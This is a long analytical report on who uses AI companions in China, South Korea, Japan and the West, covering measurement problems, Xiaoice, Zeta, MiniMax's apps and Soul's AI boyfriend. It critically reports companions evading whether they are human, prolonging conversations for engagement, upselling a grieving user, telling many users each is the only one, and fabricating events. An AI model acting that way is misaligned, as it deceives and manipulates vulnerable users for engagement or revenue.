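# Who uses AI companions in China, Japan, South Korea and the West, and whether one set of relationship norms can suit them all

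## What AI companions are and how their use is counted

An AI companion is a computer program that people talk to as a friend, a partner or an invented character. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back on them, and some users believed it understood them. In 2014 Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China, a chatbot designed mainly to form a long-term emotional connection with the user. Large language models, which arrived in the early 2020s, learn from enormous amounts of text and can hold an open-ended conversation or keep up a role. Companies built apps such as Replika and Character.AI on these models, and people also began to confide in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

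Several explanations compete for why people in one country might take to AI companions more than people in another: a surplus of men, the state of the marriage market, isolation, or a friendlier attitude to machines. Governments and companies also have to decide how a companion may behave and whether the same rules can suit users in Seoul and Chicago. Explaining any difference between countries and setting rules both require some idea of who uses companions and how much. But published estimates for the same app or activity can differ by a factor of three, or of ten, mostly because people disagree about what a companion is and who counts as a user.

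### Three kinds of product

Companion AI is any AI system that someone uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship, whether or not its maker built it for that. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a companion by its design, as an application that prompts users to engage with it "in an emotionally meaningful way", often with a good deal of personalisation. But it also includes ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude because people can use them as companions, so the two definitions cover much the same products.

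Those products come in three kinds. Dedicated companion apps sell a relationship with an AI. *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (Axios, 2026) lists Replika, Nomi.AI and Candy.AI among them. In character chat apps, users talk to, or write stories with, invented characters that an AI plays. The leading Korean example is Zeta, from the Seoul startup Scatter Lab. Its users choose a character's name, personality and interests, and the conversation then runs like an interactive novel (Jie, *Gen Z picks Zeta*, 2025). The third kind is general assistants such as ChatGPT. Their makers did not set out to build companions, but people bring their troubles to the assistants anyway.

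Companion apps and character chat are hard to tell apart, and companies have reasons to choose the label that suits them. In *Korean Entertainment AI Startup to Expand to US Market, Plans 2028 IPO* (2026), the founder of Wrtn, which makes Zeta's main Korean rival, Crack, told Reuters that Crack is about interactive storytelling and that competitors like Character.AI make "companion-style chatbots". Zeta gets both labels. Moon, writing for the Korean business site The Investor, calls it a storytelling app, while a 2026 revenue ranking reported by the news site DigitalToday lists it as a companion app and places it third in the world. Download counts can't show whether a teenager who spends the evening chatting with a romantic character is following a story or having a romance.

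Companionship is harder to measure on general assistants, because it is only part of what people use them for and no one knows how large a part. Qian and colleagues estimated that it makes up between 3.4 and 39.8 percent of use. The lower bound is the share of conversations that an Anthropic study classed as companionship, roleplay or affective conversation. The upper bound is the sum of three categories from an OpenAI study: emotional support and empathy, casual conversation and small talk, and roleplay and simulations. Much of the gap between the two depends on whether small talk counts as companionship.

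In their scan of 110 platforms, using web traffic from early 2025, general assistants such as ChatGPT account for 33.9 percent of all companion visits under the strict definition and 86 percent under the loose one. Specialised apps therefore receive most of the visits under the strict definition, but under the loose one, rules written only for those apps would miss most companion use.

### Persona, persona norm and emotional dependence

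A persona is the name, personality, manner and role that an AI system presents to a user. Personas on Zeta include gang bosses, rebellious classmates and brooding romantic leads, according to Asia News Network (2025). A general assistant with a patient, slightly formal manner also has a persona, though fewer people would think to call it that.

A persona norm is a rule for how a persona behaves in a relationship, such as whether it may declare love or must say that it is an AI. According to Jie, Scatter Lab introduced age verification and a separate adults-only "unlimited mode" in August 2025, after critics objected to sexually suggestive content on Zeta. This change is similar to a persona norm because characters may now behave with adults in ways they may not with minors. A cap on how long teenagers can use the app would not be a persona norm, because it would not change how the characters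 behave.

Emotional dependence is reliance on a companion that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other parts of life. For example, a person is emotionally dependent if they have tried several times to cut down on nightly talks with a companion, have failed, and have stopped seeing friends to make room for them. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* counts among the signs of reliance in American users that they would be unhappy to lose access to their bots. This alone doesn't show dependence, because people can be unhappy to lose a favourite newspaper without being dependent on it. Long hours don't show it either, since a person can spend two hours a night on novels without harm.

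There is more direct evidence for displacement. Research led by Aalto University, reported in *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, combined Reddit posts with in-depth interviews over two years. It found that relying on a companion for emotional support can draw users away from important human relationships, and that signs of distress in users' online language increased over the same period. However, people who post about their companions on Reddit are an unusual group, and some people may turn to a companion because their lives are already getting worse. The study gives reason to be concerned about displacement but doesn't show how common it is.

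### Four ways of counting

Companies and researchers measure adoption in four main ways, and each of them leaves something out.

Registered accounts are the easiest user figure for a company to announce and the least informative. The total includes people who signed up and soon left, counts anyone who signed up twice as two users, and almost never falls. Scatter Lab's July 2025 announcement, unusually, gave both total and active users. It had 3 million users as of June, of whom 1.1 million were active that month, according to Financial News' *Scatter Lab, Achieves Profit for 3 Consecutive Quarters* (2025). Almost two in three users had therefore not opened the app that month. The larger figure is also uncertain, since Jie puts sign-ups at already more than 3.9 million by late May. The very large totals reported for Xiaoice also count accounts, so they are not comparable with monthly figures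 from Korea or Japan.

Monthly active users are the people or accounts that open a service at least once in a month. This measure excludes abandoned accounts, but it counts a person who opened the app once out of curiosity the same as a person who talks to it every night. A company can count its own users directly, whereas outside trackers estimate from a sample of phones. The Sun Daily's *ChatGPT app sees biggest user growth in South Korea for 2025* (2025) puts the sample of WiseApp, one of the two main Korean trackers, at 4 million smartphone users. WiseApp uses this sample to estimate figures for a population of about 51 million, so each sampled user represents about 13 people.

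Estimates from the competing trackers WiseApp and Mobile Index can differ widely. ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026) reports WiseApp's estimate of 24.7 million Korean ChatGPT users in September 2026. Financial News' *My Favorite Is AI* (2026) reports Mobile Index's estimate of 17.1 million for August. The difference of 7.6 million is presumably too large to be one month's growth.

Total hours of use reflect how heavily people use a product, which user counts leave out, but they don't show how many people use it. A few thousand heavy users can log more hours than a million casual ones. Counting hours also favours slower products, because a story takes longer than an answer. The choice of measure can change how a whole market looks. ZDNet Korea reports that in the year to September 2026, the number of Koreans using generative AI apps rose by 19 percent and the hours they spent rose by 64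 percent, so the average time per user rose by about 38 percent.

Qian and colleagues used a related measure, web traffic, which has a serious weakness for comparing countries. Their data came from a web analytics service with little coverage of phone apps, and they found platforms by searching in English. They report that 52 percent of companion companies are based in the United States and 10.1 percent in China, but the American lead is at least partly a result of the search terms. They rightly warn that a larger market may exist in countries where people search in other languages.

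Of the four measures, only surveys can properly cover companion use of general assistants. ChatGPT's monthly users include people who ask it for recipes and people who tell it about their divorce, and no outside tracker can separate them. Researchers can ask people directly in a survey, but the answers depend heavily on the question.

American figures for AI companion use vary widely depending on what is counted. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts "AI companion users" at 27 percent of US adults, but its definition covers purposes ranging from romantic chat and company when lonely to advice and amusement. A third of these users, or 9 percent of adults, consider their AI a friend. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports a share that is less alarming given its broad definition, which Gülen's *72% of US teens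 are now using AI companions* (2025) gives as chatbots for personal conversations. Axios describes a survey of Americans and Britons by the independent researcher Walter Pasquarelli in which nearly 80 percent of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10 percent of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with one, and no other age group had a higher rate.

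The clearest case of wording driving a result comes from an international survey. Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries and found that, on average, 75.7 percent were willing to have AI as a companion. However, the statement they agreed with described an assistant, an AI-generated companion they would use "to support me in day-to-day tasks". It also concerned what people would do, not what they had done, and they answered in the summer of 2023. The responses of lonely people hint that respondents had practical help in mind. If the question had measured a wish for company, lonely people should have agreed noticeably more often, but the difference between more and less lonely respondents was only 0.2 percentage points.

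### Zeta and ChatGPT in October 2025

South Korea shows how these measures can differ, because outside trackers publish both user numbers and hours of use there. The figures below are WiseApp's for October 2025, as reported in TMTPost's *Korean AI Chat App "zeta" Surpasses ChatGPT in Usage Time in October* (2025). The last column is the second divided by the third.

| App | Hours in the month | Monthly active users | Hours per user |
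|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta | 73.62 million | 3.36 million | 21.9 |
| ChatGPT | 48.28 million | 21.25 million | 2.3 |

ChatGPT had more than six times as many users as Zeta, but Zeta's users spent one and a half times as many hours in total. Zeta's users, most of them under thirty, averaged roughly 42 minutes a day each, almost ten times as long as ChatGPT's. That average probably describes few of them. If half of Zeta's 3.36 million users had opened the app once and left, the other half would have averaged nearly 44 hours over the month.

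Moon puts Zeta's monthly active users in South Korea at 1.1 million, about a third of the rival figure. The total is 1.5 million, including more than 300,000 in Japan. The article is undated, but Moon almost certainly wrote it in January 2026. It refers to revenue "through November last year" and to Zeta's first place in a Japanese app ranking "last month", and DigitalToday reports the same first place for December 2025, from a statement that Scatter Lab issued on 13 January 2026. Moon doesn't explain how the users were counted or name a tracker. The count looks like the company's own, because it is close to others that Scatter Lab had given out: 1.1 million in June 2025, apparently for all countries together, and around 900,000 in August, as Asia News Network reports.

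Scatter Lab's January count of Zeta's Korean users was two-thirds lower than WiseApp's October count. The gap probably arose because the two companies counted different things, or because WiseApp's sample contains too many Zeta users and its scaling multiplies the error. Nothing else about the app in those months suggests that it lost so many users. Scatter Lab's figure deserves more weight as an estimate of the number of people, because a startup with investors to impress has every reason to announce the largest monthly count it can defend.

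The figure of 22 hours per user is more reliable than it might seem. If WiseApp scales up its sample by too large a factor, it overstates users and total hours in the same proportion, so dividing hours by users cancels the error. ChatGPT's figures allow a partial test of this. WiseApp and Mobile Index differ by more than seven million on its Korean users, but Mobile Index's figure for time per user in August 2026 was 2.3 hours, the same as WiseApp's for October 2025.

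The cancelling works only if the sample has the right mix of heavy and light users, and there is some reason to doubt that the Zeta sample does. According to Mobile Index figures in the Financial News report, Zeta users in their teens or younger averaged more than 47 hours in August 2026, and those in their twenties more than 61. These two groups made up 82 percent of users, so even if older users had spent no time on the app, the overall average would have been about 38 hours. Use may have grown a great deal in ten months, or WiseApp may pick up many people who barely use the app, which would also help to explain its high user count. The number of Zeta users is uncertain by a factor of three, but there is little doubt that they use it heavily. On any of these figures, a typical Zeta user spends at least nine times as long on it as a typical ChatGPT user spends on ChatGPT.

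Mobile Index's ranking of AI apps for August 2026 omits Zeta and Crack because Mobile Index files both under dating and chat. PolyBuzz, another character chat service, has the highest time per user in the ranking, at 13.5 hours a month, and the third-highest total time, at 1.36 million hours. At 38 hours per user, Zeta would need only about 36,000 users to overtake PolyBuzz in total time. With around a million, roughly what the company claims, it would be level with ChatGPT. The classification is reasonable enough for Mobile Index's own purposes, but it leaves the largest Korean character chat app out of the table where people would look for it. A comparison of AI apps in Korea and elsewhere that used this ranking would miss it too.

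User counts for Zeta will probably become harder to interpret. 이 (Lee) reported in *애플 심사 강화에 다운 막힌 '제타'?* (2026) that the app had disappeared from Apple's App Store by 11 November 2026, possibly because Apple had tightened its review of AI content, and that Scatter Lab was in talks with Apple. A fall in new users after that date may reflect the app's absence from the store rather than lower demand.

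### One question for many countries

App trackers differ from country to country, so a cross-national comparison is better based on a survey that asks people in each place the same questions. Kantar, a market research company, ran one online between 11 April and 2 May 2025, with 10,007 adults in Australia, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, about a thousand in each. EMARKETER's *Over 1 in 5 Adults Use AI Tools for Companionship* (2025) gives the main result in its title.

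A much larger share in the same survey, 54 percent, had used AI for at least one emotional or mental well-being purpose, according to Wigmore's report for Kantar, *The rise of AI as a source of emotional support*. The most common purpose was personal coaching or motivation, at 29 percent, which is a stretch to call companionship. Among people aged 18 to 27, 35 percent had used AI for emotional support, compared with 7 percent of those aged 60 and over.

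The survey put the same question to people in China and the West, but its published results support only a global figure for emotional uses of AI, not a comparison between the two. Wigmore breaks these uses down by generation, not by country. The country figures in Kantar's *How global consumers are leveraging AI assistants* are for daily use of AI assistants, which was 67 percent in India, 50 percent in China and 46 percent in Brazil. A person can use an assistant every day without seeking company from it. The survey covered ten countries, which did not include Japan or South Korea.

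Kantar's method would limit such a comparison even if the country figures were available. Respondents came from the company's own online panel, and people who join such panels probably take up chatbots sooner than other people. Kantar's *Community Report Summary* explains that the survey also tested question wording. Some questions had a plain version and an "empathetic" one meant to put respondents at ease, with 500 people per version in each country. With samples of 500 and a true rate near 20 percent, two countries would have to differ by about 5 percentage points before one could rule out chance. The summary is inconsistent about whether the findings come from the empathetic version alone or from both versions merged, which matters because the wording may have affected the answers.

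S&P Global Market Intelligence's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports on online adults in China, India and South Korea. In each country, about 25 percent of those who use AI use it for companionship. AI users made up 89 percent of online adults in China, 86 percent in India and 79 percent in South Korea, so around 22, 21 and 20 percent of all online adults, respectively, use AI for companionship. The countries differed much more on other uses. For example, 64 percent of Indian users wrote emails, résumés and reports with AI, compared with 25 percent of Korean users.

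These similar figures count against large national differences in the appetite for companions, but they come from a single question that was not asked in Japan or any Western country. The question also doesn't separate a person who chats with Doubao, a general assistant popular in China, on a dull evening from one who spends sixty hours a month on Zeta. Other recent surveys fill different gaps. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) covers emotional support among 4,641 people in seven countries. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 9,912 people that included Japan, the United States, Germany and Britain, but YouGov asked for opinions on whether AI companions would improve people's lives. Kantar left out Japan and South Korea, S&P left out Japan and the whole of the West, and YouGov left out South Korea and mainland China. Comparing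 all of these populations therefore means combining studies that asked different people different things.

### The ecological fallacy

Even with a perfect survey, it would be very easy to commit the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what individuals do from averages of the places they live in. In an invented example, Northland has 55 men and 45 women in every hundred young adults, while Southland has equal numbers. In Northland, 20 young adults in a hundred use an AI companion, compared with 10 in Southland. These figures don't establish that men who cannot find a partner are turning to AI, because they don't show who the users are.

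| | Men who use a companion | Women who use a companion | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 6 of 55 (11%) | 14 of 45 (31%) | 20 of 100 |
| Southland | 3 of 50 (6%) | 7 of 50 (14%) | 10 of 100 |

In both countries most users are women, and women are more than twice as likely as men to be users. Surplus men therefore cannot be the main explanation in Northland. The conclusion about individuals was wrong even though the national averages were correct. Maybe a Northland company makes a very good romance app for women.

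Solving this problem requires data on individuals within each country and a model that separates differences between individuals from differences between countries. Yankouskaya and colleagues used such a model, and their approach is useful even to readers who doubt their companionship question. They studied willingness to give AI four roles (companion, mental-health advisor, teacher and doctor), gave each country its own baseline, and estimated which people within it were more willing. Individual traits such as trust in online information, optimism, loneliness and gender accounted for about 28 percent of the variation between countries. Two people with the same measured traits could still differ by almost 30 percentage points in predicted willingness if they lived in countries at opposite ends of the list.

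So a country can differ from its neighbours for reasons that have little to do with the traits that surveys measure in its people, such as which apps are on sale, what they cost, what the law allows, and what people think it respectable to admit. National averages are still somewhat informative. If an explanation predicts a large gap between two countries and there is none, that is evidence against it. But if the gap does appear, it is only a reason to study the users themselves.

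## Companion use in China, from Xiaoice to its successors

China had an AI companion with a mass audience eight years before ChatGPT. Microsoft put Xiaoice on chat services that people there already used, such as WeChat and Weibo, so they could talk to it as easily as they messaged friends. Its designers, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), describe each part of the program and report some of their tests in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*. Because they worked for Microsoft, their paper is a good source on what the company wanted from a companion but a weaker one on how much good it did.

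### How Xiaoice worked

Before Xiaoice answered a message, its empathetic computing module rewrote the message so that it made sense on its own. If a user discussing the pop singer Ashin wrote that he neither liked nor disliked "him", the module replaced the pronoun with the singer's name. Next, classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories) labelled the topic, the user's mood and opinion, and the purpose of the message, such as a greeting or a request. The module added stored details about the user, including age, sex, occupation and interests. It then drew up a similar description of the reply Xiaoice should give, with a topic, a mood and the fixed traits of Xiaoice's character.

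The designers write the outcome as s = (Q_c, C, e_Q, e_R), where Q_c is the rewritten message, C is the conversation so far, e_Q describes the user and e_R describes the desired reply. The empathy consists of e_Q and e_R, which are lists of labels, and the rules of thumb that derive e_R from e_Q.

Xiaoice then produced a reply to fit the description, usually by reusing one it had already given another user. By May 2018 the team had stored more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies from its conversations with users, and 70 percent of its responses came from its own past conversations. A neural network wrote new replies for subjects that the store covered badly, and a third source supplied sentences from public lectures and news articles. A ranking program chose among the candidates.

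Xiaoice's persona on WeChat was an 18-year-old girl who was affectionate, funny and knowledgeable without showing off. To design it, the team collected the conversations of millions of people and labeled each person's persona "desired" or not, based on whether they swore, bullied or made improper requests. Most of the people with desired personas were young women. This shows who was polite in those conversations, not who used Xiaoice. The paper's opening example follows a male user who, over nine weeks, goes from testing Xiaoice's functions to telling it that a woman has just turned him down.

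In the first of those conversations, he asks whether Xiaoice is human, and it answers that he will know once they have chatted more. When he suggests it is a chatbot, it replies "So what?" and promises not to be indifferent to him. By the seventh week, it tells him it would do everything for him. The designers present the whole exchange as a success, though a norm requiring a companion to say that it is an AI would have ruled out the first answer.

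Xiaoice's designers mainly measured success by conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges between user and chatbot in one conversation. They calculated it over one to six months because empty replies can lengthen a single conversation but stop users from coming back. Xiaoice averaged 23 turns. One component, the topic manager, changed the subject when the user's messages became bland, and in a one-month trial it added half a turn to the average. In the designers' example, a user complains of boredom and then says that he is going to bed. Xiaoice keeps him talking about the singer Ashin, plays him one of Ashin's songs and offers to remind him about concert tickets. By this measure, the longer conversation is an improvement, even though the user might have been better off going to sleep.

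The empathy module had a different effect. In a test on Weibo, Xiaoice's active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, with no significant change in turns per session. A tenfold rise is a lot to attribute to one module, and the paper gives no figure for comparable users without it. Promotion of the new version may explain part of the increase. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) also mentions user feedback about a more positive outlook, emotional support and a sense of belonging, though disappointed users had less reason to send feedback.

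### What became of Xiaoice

Zhou and colleagues credit Xiaoice with more than 660 million "active users", by which they mean subscribed users, across five countries and more than forty platforms. The Weibo test better indicates how many people were talking to it. Even if all forty platforms had matched Weibo's 5.1 million, the total would have been about 200 million, less than a third of the published figure.

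In July 2020 Microsoft spun Xiaoice off into a separate company. Harry Shum and Li Di, who both co-wrote the paper, ran it as chairman and chief executive. The company turned to virtual partners, charging for more complex replies and voice messages, and in 2023 it began making chatbot "clones" of celebrities and ordinary people. By 2026 its main app, X Eva, had shut down and most of the founding team had left.

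### The apps that followed

Xiaoice's successors run on large language models, and most offer character chat. MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, offers Xingye in China and Talkie in other countries. ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, has Maoxiang, which some English sources call BagelBell. China Literature, an online fiction company, owns Zhumengdao. Glow was an early character chat app.

Investors were keen on companion apps in early 2024. By mid-2024, nearly all of the "six tigers", a group of leading Chinese AI startups, had one, according to KrASIA's *Emotional companion apps stumble after early hype*. A year later, nearly half of those products had faded. StepFun's Maopaoya had essentially closed by December 2024, and Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI had dropped theirs.

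QuestMobile, which tracks app use in China, provides the best overall count. It counted 71.9 million monthly active users of AI social apps in August 2025, according to Caixin's *China's AI Companions Struggle to Turn Intimacy Into Industry* (2025). AI search engines and assistants had more than 650 million, about nine times as many. Xingye and Maoxiang had each lost more than 12 percent of their monthly users in the year to June.

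Maoxiang's downloads fell much faster than its daily use in early 2025. KrASIA reports that between January and May its monthly iPhone downloads dropped from 2.64 million to 610,000, while its daily users fell from 590,000 to 490,000, or 17 percent. Xingye's monthly iPhone downloads dropped from 4.86 million to 930,000. Cuts in advertising probably explain much of the drop in downloads. One leading app, which KrASIA doesn't name, had cut its marketing budget by nearly 90 percent. Its earlier campaigns had briefly brought half of new users back on the second day, but that share soon fell to 20 or 30 percent.

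Regulators made things worse for the companies. In June 2025 they had Zhumengdao taken down over suggestive content involving minors. Another app lost about 10 percent of its monthly users every month after it returned to the app stores. To avoid trouble with regulators, one team banned the Chinese word for "take off", so users could have their accounts suspended for writing about taking off a hat.

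The figure of 71.9 million monthly users is hard to reconcile with these daily figures. QuestMobile found that in the first half of 2024 people used the mainstream companion apps on fewer than five days a month on average. If that still held in August 2025, at most 12 million people would have used them on a typical day. Maoxiang, one of the two leading apps, had about half a million daily users. The product manager of Zhipu's app told 36Kr, the Chinese outlet that wrote the KrASIA article, that only five such apps in the country had more than 10,000. Perhaps Maoxiang's daily figure, like its download figure, covers only iPhones. QuestMobile's category may also include social apps that are only partly companion apps.

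Users also seem less engaged with Chinese companion apps than with Zeta in South Korea. A Chinese user who opened an app on five days a month would have to spend more than four hours on it each day to match the 22 hours a month that Zeta's users averaged. Some people do use companions heavily. Li Linlin, a 24-year-old, exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend in two years, nearly a thousand a day. *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) reports that she lost him in the summer of 2026, when ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed companion services under new rules.

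### What MiniMax's filings add

To list its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, MiniMax had to disclose figures that most app companies keep private. Its listing document reports them for Talkie and Xingye combined.

| Talkie and Xingye combined | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users since launch, at end of period | 10.4 million | 96.1 million | 147.1 million |
| Average monthly active users | 2.9 million | 14.7 million | 20.1 million |
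| Users who paid at least once | 0.12 million | 0.59 million | 1.39 million |
| Revenue | $0.8 million | $19.5 million | $18.8 million |

The first row counts every device that ever activated one of the apps, and the second counts devices that performed at least one action in a month. By September 2025, the first figure was seven times the second.

MiniMax doesn't report users separately for the two apps, but their combined monthly users rose by 62 percent between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. If QuestMobile is right that Xingye was shrinking by June 2025, then Talkie, the foreign version, accounts for all of the growth. The 20.1 million therefore overstates Chinese demand, because it includes a large and growing number of people outside China.

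Few users paid much. Those who paid at all in the first nine months of 2025 spent about five dollars each, and advertising brought in 60 percent of the two apps' revenue. Talkie and Xingye's share of MiniMax's revenue also fell, from 64 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) puts sales to businesses and developers at 63 percent of revenue.

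### More users on assistants than on companion apps

The newest QuestMobile figures cover AI apps in general. TechNode (2026) reports that AI-native apps had 499 million monthly users in May 2026, up 85 percent in a year, and that ByteDance's assistant Doubao had 382 million. The previous year's figure of 650 million isn't comparable, because it also counted AI features inside other apps and those that phone makers build in. The average user spent 183 minutes a month on AI-native apps.

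Some of those three hours may well be companion use. China had 1.28 billion internet users in March 2026 (China Innovation Watch, 2026), so 71.9 million is between 5 and 6 percent of them. The S&P survey of online adults implies that about 22 percent use AI for companionship, roughly four times that share. The two figures cover slightly different populations, but if even half of the people who told S&P they use AI for companionship really do, more Chinese people find it in assistants such as Doubao than in companion apps. In that case, the decline of Xingye and Maoxiang is poor evidence that Chinese people have lost interest in AI companions.

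### Who the users are

Most of the evidence suggests that users are mainly young women, though none of it comes from a representative sample. A machine-written digest attached to the Caixin article describes the audience as mainly women aged 16 to 25. The digest should be treated with some caution because it also dates the figure of 71.9 million users to August 2024, a year too early. Lai and Cheon (2026), in *Fast-food Intimacy*, also cite earlier research showing that most people in China who take up AI romance are women, whereas Western studies of Replika have often used mostly male samples.

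Romance games, in which the player, typically a woman, develops a relationship with one or more scripted men, gave Chinese companies a model to copy. According to the Caixin digest, *Mr Love: Queen's Choice* had more than 7 million App Store downloads in its first month in 2017 and earned $56 million from Chinese iPhone users in 2018. More than 70 percent of its players were under 24. Their ages don't match those of AI boyfriend users very well, so the same women may not have moved on from one to the other. A user who was 16 in 2025 was eight when the game came out, and a player who was 20 then would now be too old for the main group of AI boyfriend users. The games more likely made the virtual boyfriend a familiar product and showed companies that young women would pay for one.

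Men use these products too. HiWaifu takes its name from fan slang for a fictional wife, so its customers are presumably mostly men. KrASIA reports that HiWaifu earned more than 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) in 2024. Figures for AI romance are also a poor guide to character chat as a whole, where many users may want an adventure story.

There is very little evidence on older people's use of AI companions. China Innovation Watch reports that the number of people using generative AI grew by 62 percent in the year to March 2026, including among older people and in smaller cities, but this doesn't show that older people talk to it for company. HiWaifu's founder told 36Kr that the company was exploring emotional support for seniors.

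### An AI boyfriend on Soul

Lai and Cheon looked much more closely at individual users of Soul, a social and dating app on which people, mostly in their teens and twenties, meet strangers from behind avatars. Soul added AI companions in September 2024. One is a boyfriend named JiangYu, whose username translates as "With-you".

Nobody outside the company that runs Soul knows how many people use the app's AI boyfriend, With-you. TechNode (2025) gives about 390 million registered users for the whole app, and Lai and Cheon give 29.4 million monthly active users in 2022. Lai and Cheon also write that millions of people, mostly young women, are forming romantic connections with With-you, but the closest figure they offer is the 3.59 million users who joined discussions about romance in 2024.

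The researchers interviewed 16 users between January and May 2025, and analysed 56 posts that Soul had published in With-you's name and about 30 diary entries that Lai wrote while talking to it every day. The interviewees were fifteen women and one gay man, and their average age was 24.6. All had used the feature for at least three weeks in a row, so the study leaves out people who quickly gave up on With-you, and they may well be the majority. The study can show what regular use is like and what goes wrong, but it can't measure how often things go wrong.

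Convenience was a large part of the appeal. One woman valued getting a reply at two in the morning, and another found the AI "quicker and more convenient" than her friends. A third was practising dating with it to become more confident with real men. Another had lost her mother to suicide and found in With-you a place to grieve that the people around her could not keep providing. Several mentioned the voice calls, in which With-you pauses, laughs and breathes.

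Users also felt safe from judgement. One said that she had to be gentle with her friends but could show With-you her negative side. Lai wrote in her diary that when she tried random voice matching on Soul, the same app that offers With-you, a man asked whether she was a pig for sleeping so long. She wrote that With-you was not particularly clever but was at least respectful.

It wasn't always respectful, however. Soul gave With-you the persona of a "bossy CEO", a stock hero of East Asian romance fiction who is rich, commanding and protective. In his profile, he is 188 centimetres tall, runs his own startup and wants "a little princess to spoil". Interviewees who may have enjoyed such men in novels found this one condescending, and several disliked how soon he called them "baby" or something similar. When one woman tried to slow him down, he told her she was his woman.

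Soul's business model also interfered with these relationships. The chat screen has a bar that fills as intimacy grows, a button for paying to fill it faster, and a shop for virtual gifts. When one interviewee told With-you about something painful, it suggested that she buy a teddy bear ice cream. Another wondered why a CEO needed her money. Users then discovered from one another's posts that With-you was saying the same sweet things to all of them. Lai found other women on Soul calling themselves With-you's wife, and when she confronted it, it told her that she was the only one.

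Memory failures did the most damage. With-you called one woman by a stranger's name. Another had to introduce herself again after switching from text to voice erased their conversation. It could also make up events, as when it claimed that Lai had sent it a photograph. Users responded with what Lai and Cheon call "repair work". They reminded With-you who they were and what they had told it, steered it away from unwelcome endearments, and found wordings that the content filter would allow. When this failed, they lowered their expectations. One joked that it had the memory of a goldfish, and some began to treat it as a tool rather than a boyfriend.

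This counts against the idea that companions are popular because they demand nothing. The women in the study had wanted a relationship without effort but ended up doing most of the work in it. Some of the failures may now be rarer, because models have improved greatly since early 2025 and companies compete to reduce them. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) claims that the model behind Xingye and Talkie ranked first worldwide in a test of 100-turn conversations. But a better model won't remove the sales prompts or the shared boyfriend, because those are business decisions.

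Two interviewees' remarks also hint that AI companions can displace human relationships. The woman who found With-you more convenient than her friends had begun turning to it instead of them. Another said that if she couldn't find someone like him, "maybe I'd rather not date at all". Neither remark establishes emotional dependence, and several interviewees pulled back without much trouble once the illusion broke.

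Not all users are hurt when an AI companion forgets. Lai and Cheon cite a study of Glow and similar apps in which users made a game of manipulating the AI's memory to "tame" the character. Another Chinese study found that losing chat records rarely upset people, because they considered the conversations repetitive and unimportant. Lai and Cheon attribute the difference to what Soul promises. It presents With-you as a boyfriend, who ought to remember a woman's name, but gives her no way to check or correct what he knows about her.

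## Companion use in Japan and South Korea

The Seoul startup Scatter Lab began much as Microsoft had in China, with a single AI friend for everyone. In December 2020 it launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman at university, and withdrew it less than three weeks later. Its next big product, Zeta, let users invent their own characters. Most of what is known about companion use in South Korea now concerns Zeta, which has also spread to Japan, where virtual girlfriends and boyfriends had a much longer history.

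### From Lee Luda to Zeta

Users of Scatter Lab's earlier apps had uploaded conversations with their partners for analysis, which gave the company billions of private messages from KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging app. It trained its chatbot Luda on these messages without explicit consent, according to The Star's *AI chatbot that simulates intimacy growing in popularity among South Korean teens*. Like Xiaoice, Luda picked its replies from real messages, in this case about 100 million written by women in their twenties. As a result, some replies contained real names or addresses. Luda also made offensive remarks about minorities. Regulators fined the company 103 million won (about $74,000) and ordered a full audit.

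Scatter Lab brought Luda back in 2022 with a model that wrote its own replies, and launched Zeta in April 2024. Jung Ji-su, who leads the product, told The Korea Herald that the team had expected people to enjoy "a slightly greater variety of characters". Users instead wanted to be the protagonist of a continuing story and to create the other characters themselves. Within six months they had made about 1.4 million characters, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Zeta' with AI Character Conversations Reaches 1 Million Users*.

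Zeta runs on a small language model that Scatter Lab built itself and keeps retraining. The app often shows a user two possible replies and asks which is better, then uses the choice to train the model. Jung said that what matters is whether a reply is emotionally engaging, not whether it is accurate. Xiaoice's designers took a similar but less direct approach when they measured success by the length of conversations. Zeta's method teaches the model what people enjoy when they choose, which may differ from what they would endorse after three hours on the app.

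The business also depends on people using the app for long periods. Conversation is free and unlimited, and Scatter Lab earns money from advertising and from extras such as illustrations of a scene. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, told Moon that every message costs the company money to generate, so an app funded by advertising only works if users stay highly engaged.

### Who uses the Korean apps

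The most complete recent data, for August 2026, come from the tracker Mobile Index. The table combines its figures from reports in Financial News and ZDNet Korea. The user numbers for PolyBuzz and Babechat, another character chat service, are total hours divided by hours per user. Crack's is its number of teenage users, 257,635, divided by their 47.8 percent share of all its users.

| App | Monthly users in Korea | Share in their twenties or younger | Hours per user in the month |
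|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta | disputed | 82% | over 47 (teens or younger), over 61 (twenties) |
| Crack | about 539,000 | about 90% | over 24 (teens or younger), over 30 (twenties) |
| PolyBuzz | about 101,000 | about 70% | 13.5 |
| Babechat | about 101,000 | over 91% | 4.8 |

South Korea's two leading apps are far ahead of the others. Users aged thirty and under alone spent about 13 million hours on Crack, nearly ten times the total for PolyBuzz.

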